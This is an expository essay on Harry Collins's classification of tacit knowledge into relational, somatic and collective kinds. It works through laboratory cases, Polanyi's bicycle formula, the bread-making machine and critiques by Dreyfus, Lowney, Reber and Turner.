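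Checkhov's visits taught the Glasgow group several things. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov pumped for about half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for most of what they needed to learn, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. The group had hung the crystal on long threads like those planned for the real detectors, but he used very short ones, which are less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency. He also brought fine Chinese silk to use instead of their steel piano wire. They saw from his constant small adjustments how much the clamp mattered. Most of all, they learned patience. They had been inclined to believe a Q when several runs gave the same value, but Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it.

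He also taught them about grease. A film of fat where the thread meets the crystal prevents friction, but too much makes the crystal wobble and too little lets the thread stick and slip. One of his methods was to loop a thicker, larded thread around the crystal first, to leave a thin track of fat for the fine thread. The other was to run the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group took up the ear method, found by trial and error that only some of them had suitable skin, and then recorded in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread.

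### Sorting the ingredients

Collins sorted the sapphire ingredients himself, using his 2001 list. The table below applies the 2010 forms to both cases. Its classification of the laser case is based on what the builders told Collins.

| Ingredient | Why it went unsaid | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Laser: details useful to rivals | Laboratories feared competitors | Relational, concealed |
| Laser: rough electrodes will do | The source supplied exact equations, and the learners did not think to question them | Relational, mismatched saliences |
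| Laser: transformer inductance | Most builders thought it insignificant | Relational, unrecognized |
| Laser: short top lead | Builders copied it without knowing that it mattered | Relational, unrecognized (if it was knowledge) |
| Sapphire: poorer vacuum for trial runs | Published reports leave out trial runs | Relational, concealed or mismatched saliences |
| Sapphire: very short thread | Its length did not look like an important choice | Relational, concealed or mismatched saliences |
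| Sapphire: care in clamping | Nobody has exact words for a degree of care | Relational, ostensive |
| Sapphire: right amount of grease | Nobody has exact words for the amount | Relational, ostensive, and probably somatic |
| Sapphire: patience | Scientists do not usually report how hard a result was to get | Relational, concealed by convention |

Grease is the hardest to classify. Collins found elements of mismatched salience, pointing and unrecognized knowledge in it, but his list of 2001 had no separate entry for bodily skill. When a run he watched gave a lower Q than expected, the experimenter, whom he calls Ericson, blamed the grease and said he could more or less tell by looking at the band it left. Ericson said he had "a feel for what's enough and what's too much" from having done this before. If one look at a good band were enough to learn this, the knowledge would be ostensive. Since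 Ericson learned it from repeated runs, some of it is probably somatic, and an instrument that measured the thickness of the film might work better than his eye. The visits supplied materials as well as know-how, since the skin behind a colleague's ear was a source of grease.

The table contains no collective knowledge. Collins found that none had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of science. Comparing two laboratories can reveal only what one of them lacks, so it misses what all physicists have in common.

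### Any item, but never all of them

In his reply to reviewers, Collins says that people can easily make relational knowledge explicit, "at least a bit at a time". The sapphire case shows that time isn't the only thing that stops them from doing it all at once. A book on such measurements by Braginsky and two colleagues had appeared in English in 1985. It recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. So two of the things that Glasgow lacked had been in print for over ten years. But Collins points out that a reader could easily assume the drawing was schematic and that the length of the thread didn't matter. And a reader couldn't learn from the remark about pork fat that grease can decide whether the experiment works.

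A new experiment has an indefinite number of features that might matter. A report that listed them all would include the colour of the bench and the make of the pump along with the length of the thread, and readers still would not know which to copy exactly. A useful report has to leave most things out, so its author has to guess what readers already know. Some guesses will be wrong, and different readers will need different corrections. Meanwhile, the experimenters keep changing the procedure and do not yet fully understand the latest version.

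Collins thinks scientists could fix one omission in a few lines by reporting how long they took to get a result the first time and how many runs they still need for each new sample. In his invented example, a group needed 17 months and about 165 runs at first, and now needs around seven runs per sample. These figures would not teach anyone how to clamp a thread, but a group that had failed twenty times could use them to judge whether it should be worried.

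### Whether the short lead was knowledge

Thornton doubts that the top lead belongs in a discussion of knowledge at all. Its proper length was certainly tacit in the sense that nobody knew it explicitly, but nobody seems to have known it in any other way either. Builders made the leads short because they were copying earlier lasers, and none of them was responding to the length.

Collins counts anyone who can ride a bicycle as knowing how to ride it, so by his standard an early builder who could reliably produce working lasers knew how to build them. But the builder need not have known anything about the lead, just as someone can know how to get to work by bus without knowing, even tacitly, that the bus has a diesel engine.

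One way to decide is to ask what the person would have done if the detail had been different. In the nonsense-syllable experiment that Polanyi reported, people came to expect a shock after certain syllables, so they were responding to something real even though they could not identify those syllables when questioned. If someone had handed an early laser builder a longer wire, he would probably have fitted it without hesitating. The caretaker would likewise have shut the boiler-room door if the school had moved the bell. On this test, Thornton is right about the lead. The builders had a good design and a sensible habit of copying what worked, but nobody had yet discovered that the lead was important.

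The man who could not easily copy his own laser supports the same conclusion. If he had known how to build it, even tacitly, he should have been able to do it again. He had one working laser and only partly understood why it worked.

"Unrecognized knowledge" therefore covers two situations. An expert may respond to a detail without realizing that it matters, as Checkhov might have kept adjusting a clamp in a certain way because it felt right. An observer can find this out by watching for what makes the expert stop and adjust. Or the expert may only have copied the detail along with everything else. In that case, questioning or watching the expert won't reveal that it matters, and someone has to vary the apparatus and see what happens. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only needs a working laser soon, because they can copy the whole apparatus, including the wire.

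### Whether "relational" is the right name

The *Appel à contributions/ Call for Papers* for Philosophia Scientiæ's special issue on Collins's book gives his definition of relational knowledge as knowledge that people could explicate but have not, for contingent reasons to do with the relation between them. Two of the issue's editors, Léna Soler and Sjoerd Zwart, question both the definition and the name in their own contribution, *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*. They argue that the principle that really separates this kind from the other two calls for a different name.

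The forms themselves give good reason to agree that "relational" is a poor name. Concealment and mismatched saliences do depend on how two people stand to each other. But the caretaker's two hundred radiators would take just as long to list however well everyone in the school got along, and relations between people don't explain why no one noticed that the open door mattered. No one else was involved when the man copied his own laser. In all the forms, the obstacle is accidental, and nothing about human bodies or communities would prevent someone from removing it. The name is also too broad, since people acquire collective knowledge through their relations with others too.

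Soler and Zwart also see a serious asymmetry between relational knowledge on one side and somatic and collective knowledge on the other. The names suggest one, since "somatic" and "collective" refer to where the knowledge is, in a body or a community, while "relational" refers only to why it has not been made explicit. They propose dividing relational knowledge into sub-types, one of which raises the possibility of tacit knowledge that is both individual and intellectual. Collins seems to have no place for such knowledge. A mathematician's private sense of which proofs are worth attempting might be an example, since it is not a bodily skill in any ordinary sense and her colleagues may not share it.

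The name's one practical merit is that it leads learners to talk to somebody, which was the right way for the laser builders to get most of the knowledge they lacked.

Soler and Zwart also suggest that knowledge can change from one kind into another, which they say Collins did not consider. A beginner at the piano can say which finger plays each note of a passage because her teacher has told her. After ten years she plays it without thinking and may have to watch her own hand to find out the fingering. Knowledge she could once state has become somatic. The reverse also seems possible. If someone found the best thickness for the film of grease, in thousandths of a millimetre, and sold a device for applying it, a number that anyone could write down would replace Ericson's feel for the right amount.

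Collins's sapphire paper described how difficult procedures become routine. Contact between scientists brings out what some of them had not thought to say, and better science reveals details that nobody had recognized. A skill can also spread through a whole field while still tacit, or a manufacturer can package the experiment so that nobody needs the skill. In most of these cases, tacit knowledge becomes explicit, common or unnecessary. Soler and Zwart suggest that knowledge may stay tacit while the reason it is tacit changes. If so, a sorting like the one in the table holds only for a particular date, which further supports their rule of always saying for whom and when.

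### What it costs to write things down

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray, in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), think their colleagues have come to use "tacit" far too freely. In their view, most of the knowledge people call tacit is merely unwritten, because writing it down would cost more than it returned. The main cost comes at the start, when people have to work out a vocabulary and a way of describing the knowledge, and each further copy is cheap. Writing knowledge down is most worthwhile when many people will use it, especially if they are far away and it will not soon be out of date.

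If working out a good description takes effort *F*, and each of *n* learners saves effort *s* by reading it instead of making a visit, writing it is worthwhile when *n* × *s* is greater than *F*. For the TEA laser in 1971, *n* was small, and the design was changing so quickly that a description might soon have been useless. But teaching people in person also took time. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that the demand for talks and conference appearances had halted his development work for a full year.

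Cowan, David and Foray also observe that a group may work from a written source its members know so well that they no longer mention it. An outsider watching them would think their knowledge was tacit, although it is written down. This is close to what Collins means by mismatched saliences. The economists and Collins also agree about concealed and logistically demanding knowledge, which people could write down but have reasons not to.

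Collins and the economists disagree about unrecognized knowledge. Nobody can weigh the cost of writing a sentence about the laser's top lead before anyone suspects that the lead matters. A laboratory could pay for experiments to find out which parts of its laser are important, but most of the money would go to making the discovery rather than writing it down. The two sides disagree even more about somatic and collective knowledge. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle has been cheap to print for decades, but it has not taught people to ride. Collins thinks that no amount of money would at present buy a full description of collective knowledge. The economists accept that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words, but they set it aside as of little interest to them. That is reasonable if there is not much of it, but the amount is in dispute.

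An outsider can't always easily tell which account is right, because people who could explain something may have an interest in claiming that they can't. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that secrets and other relational knowledge deserve more attention than Collins gives them, partly because people strategically exploit the vague line between tacit and explicit, as in labour conflicts. Workers who fear replacement have good reason to insist that nobody could learn their job from a manual, while their employer has equally good reason to say that anybody could.

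The economic account also has to distinguish what people would gain or lose by sharing their knowledge from what others would gain. A scientist could report how many runs a measurement took in a few lines and might save other groups months, yet scientists leave the figures out because, as Collins says, admitting to so much difficulty would look like weakness. Similarly, Collins estimates that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on the laser's electrodes, but the laboratory that already had a simple way of making them would have saved nothing by sharing it.

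## Recognizing somatic tacit knowledge: skill in body and brain

A person can understand every symbol in Polanyi's rule for balancing a bicycle and still fall off. Tacit knowledge is somatic if somebody could describe the task well enough for a machine, or a person with faster reactions, to do it from the description, because the obstacle is then in the performer's body or brain.

Anyone can claim that science could eventually describe a skill, so the claim is more convincing when some of the work has already been done. Physicists can write down the forces on a bicycle, and an instrument can measure how strongly custard drags on a spoon. Without a formula, a measurement or a machine as evidence, calling a skill somatic is a guess, though it may be a good one.

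### The formula in use

Polanyi's rule says only what the radius of the turn is proportional to. To get actual distances, one needs the strength of gravity, *g*, which is about 9.8 metres per second squared:

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *α*)

For leans of a few degrees, the tangent of the angle is almost proportional to the angle, so this agrees with Polanyi. Suppose a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second is leaning 5 degrees to the left. The tangent of 5 degrees is about 0.087, so the radius is 25 / (9.8 × 0.087), or about 29 metres. On a curve of exactly that radius, she will go on leaning at 5 degrees. To come upright she has to turn a little more sharply, and if she turns less sharply she will keep falling. At 10 metres per second, the radius for the same lean is about 116 metres, four times as large.

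On a bicycle with its wheels a metre apart, following a curve with a 29-metre radius requires turning the front wheel by about two degrees. At the higher speed, the required angle is half a degree. The cyclist would have to judge her lean, do the division and turn the handlebars by the right amount before the lean changed. If her centre of gravity is a metre above the ground and she does not steer, a lean of 5 degrees becomes 10 in about 0.4 seconds, and people need roughly half that time to react to even a simple signal. A robot with a tilt sensor can repeat the calculation hundreds of times a second.

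### Cycling on the Moon

Collins uses the example of cycling on the Moon to argue that this difficulty comes from us and not from cycling.

Gravity on the Moon is about a sixth as strong as on Earth. A rider's toppling time is inversely proportional to the square root of gravity, so she would topple about 2.5 times more slowly there, and her lean would take a second to double. If she also rode 2.5 times more slowly, at 2 metres per second, she would need the same 29-metre curve as on Earth.

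She still could not work out the 29 metres in a second. But she might be able to follow a simpler instruction that would take too long to apply on Earth, such as "if you tip to the left, steer left until you stop tipping". Nobody has tried this, and a second may be too short even for the simpler instruction. If so, Collins's argument would still hold, because a smaller moon with weaker gravity would give her more time.

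A similar check on Earth is to slow a task down or replay it and see whether instructions start to work. Most spectators at a tennis match cannot tell whether a fast serve touched the line, but nearly all of them can tell from a slow-motion replay. The line judge therefore sees faster than they do but does not understand tennis any better.

### Skills of the brain

Collins counts the brain as part of the body, so fast recognition is somatic tacit knowledge, as balance is. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes a passage in which he writes that the human, considered as an "individual body and brain", is continuous with animals and the physical world, except in how we choose what to do and how to do it.

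A chess grandmaster can glance at a position and see a strong move without being able to say how she found it. Computers have long played better than any human, and what counts as checkmate does not depend on the observer. The grandmaster's ability to find strong moves therefore passes the test for somatic knowledge, although few people would call chess a physical skill.

Henry's review in the Polanyi Society's journal gives two medical examples. In the first, he imagines a rash that depends on small changes in a patient's temperature and antibody levels. The patient cannot say exactly when it started or how it has changed, because her memory is unreliable and nobody can feel antibodies. But doctors could build a machine to record all this. The second example is a doctor's tone of voice. Other studies had linked tone to patients' satisfaction, but the patients he interviewed rarely mentioned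 it. He suggests they could not attend to it while talking and trying to remember their symptoms.

This is plausible for the consultation itself. But he interviewed the patients while they watched a recording, when they no longer had to do all those things at once, and most still didn't mention tone. Perhaps they noticed it but thought it too obvious to mention, in which case the knowledge would be relational.

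Henry also thought, writing in 2011, that no machine could reliably identify a rash that kept changing its colour, shape and position, and he attributed people's ability to do so to collective knowledge. Image-recognition programs have since learned to identify many skin conditions from photographs, which suggests that much of the ability was somatic and merely hard to program. His other example of collective knowledge, knowing how bad a rash must be before someone goes to a doctor, is more convincing, because that threshold varies between cultures and can't be determined by measuring the skin.

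### Limits and materials

Somatic tacit knowledge has two types. Some skills stay tacit because of the body's limits, and others are possible because of the body's particular make-up. Balancing on a bicycle is mainly the first type, since we could ride by following instructions if we were quicker.

A potter's touch is mainly of the second type. Her fingertips are soft and wet, and they give a little when they meet a lump in the turning clay. A steel finger following exactly the same path would probably tear the bowl. Because her skin makes this adjustment, she has never had to notice it, and even a complete record of her movements would leave it out. Slowing everything down would not help a machine, which would need soft fingers too, or a quite different method, such as pressing the clay into a mould.

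In *Ineffable, Tacit, Explicable and Explicit*, a review of Collins's book, Charles Lowney says Dreyfus thinks that what the human body makes possible separates us from the computers we can build. Collins treats this difference as a practical problem, since some other material could in principle do what flesh and brain cells do. But the description might have to be so long that nobody would ever build the machine.

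Learners need different help with each type. When the obstacle is a limit, an instrument can often compensate, as a thermometer does for a cook who can't judge the heat of oil by eye. When the skill depends on how the body is built, learners have to find out what their own hands will do, which usually takes practice because their hands differ from the teacher's.

The mould also shows that a machine may do a person's work without revealing much about how the person does it. Turner (2014), in *Introduction*, notes that machines can do the things that somatic limits make mysterious, although they do them in a different way. He adds that, on Collins's own view, one thing can stand in for another whether or not they work alike inside. A factory full of moulds is good evidence that people can describe how to make a bowl, but almost no evidence of how the potter makes one.

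### Actions that a machine can copy

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish two types of action, which helps to show where somatic knowledge stops. **Mimeomorphic actions**, such as entering a code to open a door, can be done with the same movements every time, so any person or machine that reproduces the movements reproduces the action. **Polimorphic actions**, such as greeting a neighbour, require movements that depend on social context. A man who gives his neighbour the same wave and "good morning" each of the five times they pass before lunch will soon seem to be mocking her.

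Neither word describes how hard an action is. A golf swing is mimeomorphic but can take years to learn. A nod is an easy movement, but people need to understand a good deal about an auction to know when a nod there is a bid. People also don't have to repeat a mimeomorphic action in exactly the same way. Entering the door code with a different finger each day is still mimeomorphic, because a machine could do the job using the same finger every time.

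A machine can take over a mimeomorphic action without understanding it, so the knowledge a person needs for the movements themselves is somatic. Collins grants that teaching people even these actions is "a complicated business, involving personal contact", but he denies that we can learn anything about the knowledge itself from this. A long apprenticeship is therefore poor evidence that a skill is collective.

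### The bread-making machine

In the 1980s, the Japanese company Matsushita tried to build a baker's craft into a home bread-maker. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the story famous in 1995. As Gourlay retells it, the first prototype did not make tasty bread, and a master baker could not tell the engineers what they needed to know. A member of the team apprenticed herself to him and noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it, which turned out to be the secret. Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that the company had made the baker's tacit knowledge explicit and built it into the machine and its manual.

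Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this conclusion by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what people had to do before and after mechanization. The comparison is useful because they examined the jobs one by one, whereas the story of the twist seems to concern the baker's skill as a whole.

Knowing that the dough needs a twist is relational knowledge. The baker had not mentioned the twist, perhaps because he had never noticed it, but his apprentice could describe it in a few words once she had seen it. Knowing how to knead well by hand is somatic knowledge. A beginner who has been told about the twist will still knead badly at first. A motor can do the kneading, however, because the same movements work for batch after batch.

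Judging whether a loaf is acceptable takes collective tacit knowledge. Loaves from home bread machines usually have a hole in the bottom where the paddle was. Most owners don't mind this in toast, but a baker might have trouble selling the same loaf in a shop, and a guest might take it as a sign of affection or of laziness, depending on the household. The machine can bake without this knowledge because its owner decides whether the loaf will do. Collins uses the term "social prosthesis" for the way people unthinkingly supply what a machine lacks.

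The team member, Tanaka, called the movement a "twisting stretch". *Articulating Tacit Knowledge* asks what the phrase did, if it did not convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. The answer probably depends on who heard it. For someone learning to knead, it would be a hint about what to watch for, much like the tune that golfers hum. For the engineers, who did not intend to learn to knead, it identified a movement that their machine had to produce, but it did not help them find a way to produce it.

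### Hands are a poor guide

Collins's point that a craft usually involves all three kinds of tacit knowledge applies even to crafts done by hand all day, such as baking and hairdressing. In hairdressing, cutting a straight line with scissors is somatic. A trainee who cuts a wet fringe to the right length will find it too short when it dries, because wet hair stretches. This knowledge is relational because someone can tell him in a sentence. Knowing how much to take off when a customer asks for "just a trim" is collective, and the right amount was different in 1970.

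All three involve the trainee's hands at the moment he makes the cut. We can sort them by imagining one change at a time. The first test is whether the instructions would be enough if he had steadier hands or quicker eyes, which would help him cut a straight line. The second is whether the same cut would still be right if the customers came from another country or decade, since they might mean something different by a trim.

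Lowney doubts that such a division is always possible. He asks whether the body or the culture determines the right next chord when a jazz musician improvises, and whether anyone can cleanly tell them apart. Sometimes the two can be separated. A pianist with small hands will avoid certain chords however much his audience would like them, and listeners used to an older style may dislike a chord that he finds easy to play. But he has spent years practising the music his culture admires, so the movements that come easily to him already reflect its taste. There may be no clear answer to what caused him to play a chord, but the narrower question of what stops another pianist from learning to play it is usually easier to answer.

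### Whether experts follow hidden rules

Hubert Dreyfus objected to the idea that a skilled person follows rules too fast to notice. He described five stages by which people become experts, for example at driving. The beginner follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. The expert no longer does, and Dreyfus saw no reason to suppose that the old rules still operate unconsciously. The expert simply responds to the situation, which she can do because she has a body that has been in many similar ones.

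In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) recalls that Dreyfus expected computers would never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can spell out as the explicit instructions computers need. Collins expected much the same of driving in traffic, but for a social reason. Cars now drive themselves in traffic.

Dreyfus is probably right about people, and the example of the bicycle supports his view. A bicycle moving fast enough corrects small leans by itself, because its front wheel tends to turn into the fall. Together, the rider and the bicycle follow something close to the curve in Polanyi's formula, but nothing in the rider needs to correspond to the formula or calculate it. So it would be a mistake to say that cyclists know the formula unconsciously.

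Collins's test is whether a description would be enough for some performer without human limits to exercise the skill. The result doesn't depend on whether human experts use such a description themselves, so the absence of hidden rules in a human driver is no evidence that a machine can't drive.

*When Tacit is Not Tacit Enough* criticizes Collins from a similar direction, using the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, who also influenced Dreyfus. It treats the idea of strings as a symptom of a badly posed problem, and suggests that the tacit knowledge Collins describes is either not truly tacit or not tacit enough. Like Thornton's objection, this criticism is a more serious problem for Collins's theory of knowing than for his account of what stops people from passing on a skill.

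But the machines that have succeeded also raise a difficulty for Collins. Many of them rely on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Developers need not write any rules for the task. They train a network on examples, adjusting the strengths of its connections until its outputs are mostly right. So Dreyfus may have been right that explicit rules were a poor way to get a computer to drive, and wrong only in thinking there was no other way. Lowney argues that such networks resemble human skill because they pass information through "hidden layers" of units whose functions even programmers cannot directly access.

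If such a network drives a car, has anyone described driving? Collins can answer that the network runs on an ordinary digital computer, so someone could print out every number and step. Lowney replies that a description at that level would not capture what the system is doing, just as you could not tell from a complete physical description of a steam engine whether it was working or broken. Both points seem correct, and both fit within Collins's own four senses of "explicable". The printout makes driving explicit by mechanization, since another computer could use it to drive, but it does not explain driving, and a learner driver could not use it.

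A trained network can also mislead anyone applying the test. A chess program can become very strong by playing only against itself, because the rules of chess settle who has won. A program that has learned from thousands of haircuts which ones customers liked may also do well, but it has learned the customers' taste and will need new examples when that taste changes, so its success would not show that judging a haircut is a somatic skill. With any machine that learned from people, one also has to ask where its standard of success came from.

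### Lowney's martial artist

Lowney thinks Collins made bodily skill look mechanical by choosing examples such as copy typing, where the whole aim is to reproduce something. In the fighting arts, though, a fighter's body may respond both creatively and correctly to a strike it has never met before.

Collins's reply about the baseball bat doesn't quite answer this, because the customs of the art explain why the fighter doesn't pick up a bat but not how her arm found a new way to block the blow. Lowney made this point himself in 2026. He accepts that a social setting constrains what a fighter does, and he claims that the body shows something similar at its own level, trying out many movements and sometimes coming up with one that no instructor had suggested. A brown-belt student may try for months to follow the instructions for putting the power of his hips into a punch, until one day his body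 "realizes" how.

This is familiar to anyone who has learned a sport, and it shows that a body can find solutions its owner did not plan, but not that nobody could describe those solutions. A response can be new to the performer and still fall under a description that somebody else could write. Polanyi's formula, for example, gives the right curve for every combination of speed and lean, including those no cyclist has ever met, so a robot using it would respond correctly to new situations.

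Lowney also disputes Collins's view of training. Collins compares training animals, fighters and neural networks to operant conditioning, in which a trainer rewards the wanted behaviour until it becomes habitual, and he considers this mechanical. Lowney answers that conditioning only makes a response more probable. If you train a dog to sit and a rabbit then runs by, the dog "still has a difficult decision to make". That may be true, but a loaded die also makes one result more probable without guaranteeing it, so probability alone cannot distinguish a creative body from a mechanism.

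His deepest argument comes from Polanyi, who held that machines and organisms obey the laws of physics but also have principles of their own that those laws do not contain. A running engine and a seized one both obey the laws of physics, and only someone who knows what engines are for can tell which has failed. On this view, a skill can never be fully reduced to causes and effects in the body, even if a robot can perform it.

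This may well be true, but it helps little with sorting. Lowney says that for Polanyi even a sieve is irreducible in this sense, yet people have no trouble writing down how to make one. To sort the fighter's skill, we can separate two standards. She avoided the blow if her head was out of the way when the fist arrived, and a good enough machine could learn to do that too. But whether her move was acceptable in a karate competition depends on what people who practise karate accept.

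### Learning without noticing

Psychologists have studied tacit knowledge in the laboratory, mostly as something that happens inside one person. Arthur Reber began studying what he called implicit learning in the 1960s. He used a small diagram of permitted paths to generate rows of letters, and had volunteers memorize some of the rows. He then told them that the rows followed rules and asked them to sort new rows by whether they obeyed those rules. The volunteers did clearly better than chance but could say little about the rules.

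Collins and Reber (2013) report in *Ships that pass in the night* that neither had read or cited the other's work, although both had made their careers studying tacit knowledge. They spent many months comparing their approaches and presented the exchange as a case study of how two disciplines can overlook each other's work.

Reber's volunteers are a good test case for Collins's kinds because their knowledge involved no physical skill and belonged to no community. The rules were relational knowledge of the concealed sort for a volunteer during the experiment. Reber could have shown her the diagram, and she could have used it to check each row letter by letter. But she could not have acquired her quick sense that a row looked right just by looking at the diagram. A computer can sort the rows perfectly from the same diagram, so by Collins's test the obstacle lay in her brain and the knowledge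 was somatic.

This also suggests a place in Collins's scheme for individual, intellectual tacit knowledge, which *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* could not find there. If the brain is part of the body, a mathematician's private sense of which proofs are worth attempting might be somatic. To classify it that way, we would need some reason to think science could describe it, and we would have to exclude whatever part of it depends on what other mathematicians currently find interesting. The label is awkward because most people would not expect "somatic" to cover mathematics.

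Reber's work also supports a more serious challenge. If one person's brain can absorb a grammar without the person noticing, then perhaps everyone who speaks English has done the same on a larger scale, and there is no need for a separate kind of knowledge that belongs to a community. Collins would not accept this. Turner calls Collins's position "Social Cartesianism", the view that the individual merely shares in what the collectivity knows.

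The two accounts can be reconciled because they answer different questions. Reber studied how people acquire knowledge, which may happen in the same way whether the rules come from a diagram or from a nation. Collins asks what makes a person's answers right. Reber's diagram was fixed, so a volunteer with a perfect memory would still sort the rows correctly thirty years later. But someone who came home after thirty years abroad and used the slang she remembered perfectly would make people laugh, because the slang would have changed while she was away.

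## Recognizing collective tacit knowledge: what a community holds

Collective tacit knowledge can go out of date without anyone forgetting anything, as the returning traveller's slang did. This suggests testing for it by asking whether the right way to do a task would change if the community changed its habits but the physical task stayed the same. If it would, even a complete description of current practice will mislead someone who relies on it later or in another place. The physical task has to stay the same because a boiler manual also goes out of date when the school buys a new boiler, and that has nothing to do with anyone's customs.

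Knowledge can pass this test without being tacit. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. The correct side of the road depended entirely on what Swedes did, and older instructions became dangerous overnight. Yet the government could tell everyone the new rule in one sentence. The first question is therefore whether anyone could state the knowledge. The test for collective knowledge applies only to what learners still get wrong after people have told them all they can. For example, the government could not have told a Swedish cyclist how long drivers would hesitate at junctions that first morning, or when they would stop hesitating.

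### Cycling in traffic

A cyclist is waiting to cross a road when the driver of an approaching car flashes his headlights. In Britain this usually means "go ahead", although the official Highway Code tells drivers to flash only to show that they are there. In some other countries it means "I am not stopping". Crossing after the flash is therefore sensible in Britain but could kill her in those countries, even though she balances and sees equally well in both places.

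Pittsburgh has a custom that contradicts the written rule even more plainly. When the light turns green, drivers going straight let the first car waiting to turn left go ahead of them. Isegoria's blog post *If some idiot from the South tried to be polite* quotes an essayist who did not know about this "Pittsburgh Left". Left-turning drivers and people on the pavement yelled at him, though the Pennsylvania Driver's Handbook requires drivers turning left to yield.

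Both customs can be stated in a sentence, so a visitor who has not heard of them lacks relational knowledge. The collective part is what she still has to learn after somebody has told her the customs. She must judge whether the driver flashed at her or at the van behind her, whether he comes from somewhere with a different custom, and how long she can hesitate before he gives up and drives on. A longer guide would help with some of this, but it would describe only the drivers of one city in one year.

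Collins made the same point in a 2010 *New Scientist* article, which Kiesling quotes in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*. He wrote that traffic conventions are "impossible to describe in moment-to-moment detail" and that only humans can know them. Driverless cars have since shown that he was too pessimistic about machines. But like the program trained on haircuts, they would presumably need new examples or instructions if a city's drivers began to use their headlights differently.

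### From language to the group

Language is Collins's main example of collective knowledge, and it shows most clearly how his argument works. The argument has four steps.

1. The group determines what is correct. If one speaker starts calling Tuesday "Wednesday", she is wrong. If everybody else does, she is wrong to go on saying "Tuesday".
2. The group's standard keeps shifting, usually without anyone deciding that it should. A full stop at the end of a short message was once merely correct, but many people now find it curt.
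3. Individuals keep up by taking part. Someone who leaves the community will gradually fall behind, however good her memory.
4. The group therefore holds the knowledge, and individuals draw on it.

The first three steps are hard to deny, at least for language. The fourth doesn't follow from them without further argument. A railway company decides when the train leaves and may change the time next month, but a passenger who has looked up the time knows it herself and isn't merely borrowing the company's knowledge.

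Collins could answer that language has nothing like a train's timetable. A dictionary records some of how people speak, but it is usually out of date and leaves out much of what makes a remark sound friendly or rude. The only complete authority is how speakers go on to use the language. This does distinguish language from the train, but it doesn't settle whether the knowledge belongs to the group or each speaker has her own.

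Collins's book supports the fourth step by comparing a society to a brain. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review by a specialist in science education at Cambridge, quotes the main passages. A brain consists of neurons that send each other signals, and Collins suggests that brains linked by speech likewise form "one big neural net". On this view, each person is a "temporary and leaky repository of collective knowledge". According to Collins, anyone who accepts that a network of cells can know something that no single cell knows should accept the same of a network of people.

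### How strong the claim is

Readers often take Collins to claim more than he does. Henry writes that collective knowledge can "never be made wholly explicit", even with massive supercomputers or armies of researchers. Taber, who disliked the argument, also reads it as claiming that no machine could have such knowledge even in principle. Lynch more carefully calls collective knowledge "perhaps impossible" to convey explicitly. Collins himself used the word "impossible" in the *New Scientist* article, which partly explains the confusion.

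The book makes a weaker claim. It calls collective knowledge strong "because we know of no way to describe it" or to build machines that have or even mimic it. In the preface, Collins says that this holds "for now and the foreseeable future", and that anyone who wants to make such knowledge explicit must first solve what he calls the socialization problem, roughly how to get something to take on a society's ways as a person does. He told his reviewers that the book claims only what anyone can foresee now and does not prophesy.

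The difference affects which objections work. Taber argues that if people can detect the cues that guide their behavior, somebody could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. This is a reasonable objection to a claim of impossibility, but Collins can accept it and still say that nobody knows how to begin doing this.

The weaker claim also supports fewer conclusions. One of Henry's patients was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one. Henry says that no one could derive a universal formula for such judgements. That may be right, but a researcher might well find a formula that predicts what most patients in one country will say this year, and Collins's claim does not rule that out. Collins would expect the formula to fail as people's ideas of a kind doctor changed, and he would not know how to write one that kept up. What is foreseeable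 also changes over time. Collins was writing in 2010, and language models have since learned to produce fluent text, which at least casts doubt on the idea that machines cannot even mimic collective knowledge.

Collins treats the social as something that explains (an explanans), not something that needs explaining (an explanandum). He remarks that this ought to be the essence of sociological thinking "but mostly isn't". If someone asks why a cyclist waited at a junction, he can point to the conventions of her city. If someone asks how she learned those conventions, he can say that she took part in the city's traffic, but he offers no detailed mechanism. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and it is often sensible to stop before reaching the workings of the brain. But the missing mechanism leaves his account vulnerable to anyone who can explain the same behaviour without assuming that a group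 knows anything.

### Habits that mesh

Stephen Turner, a philosopher at the University of South Florida, thinks he can do this. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people routinely confuse the social with the collective. When one cyclist waves and another goes ahead, that is a social fact, because two people have interacted. A collective fact would be about something a group has as a group. He says Collins, like many others, claims there must be collective facts but supports the claim with evidence only about interaction.

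Turner traces the mistake to the neo-Kantians, followers of Immanuel Kant who popularized the idea that the members of a group share presuppositions. They start from something people do, such as communicating or following the law, work out what one would have to assume for it to make sense, and conclude that the people who do it share that assumption. Working out the assumption is a matter of logic, but the conclusion is a factual claim about a group and needs its own evidence. Suppose two cyclists meet at a narrow bridge and one lets the other cross. The one who waited may have been tired, and the other may never wait for anybody, so the encounter doesn't show that they share a rule about who goes first.

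Turner had been making a broader version of this argument since the 1990s. According to *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory*, he held in 1994 that when people behave alike, they produce and reproduce habits, and that every causal account of how they come to share the same practice ends in absurdity. In *Practice Then and Now*, Turner recalls that his target was the idea that participants in an activity have "the same tacit possessions". It is hard to see how they would get them, since people can't simply hand over knowledge that nobody can put into words. Each learner has to develop something of her own from what she has seen others do and what happened when she tried it, and no two learners have had the same experiences.

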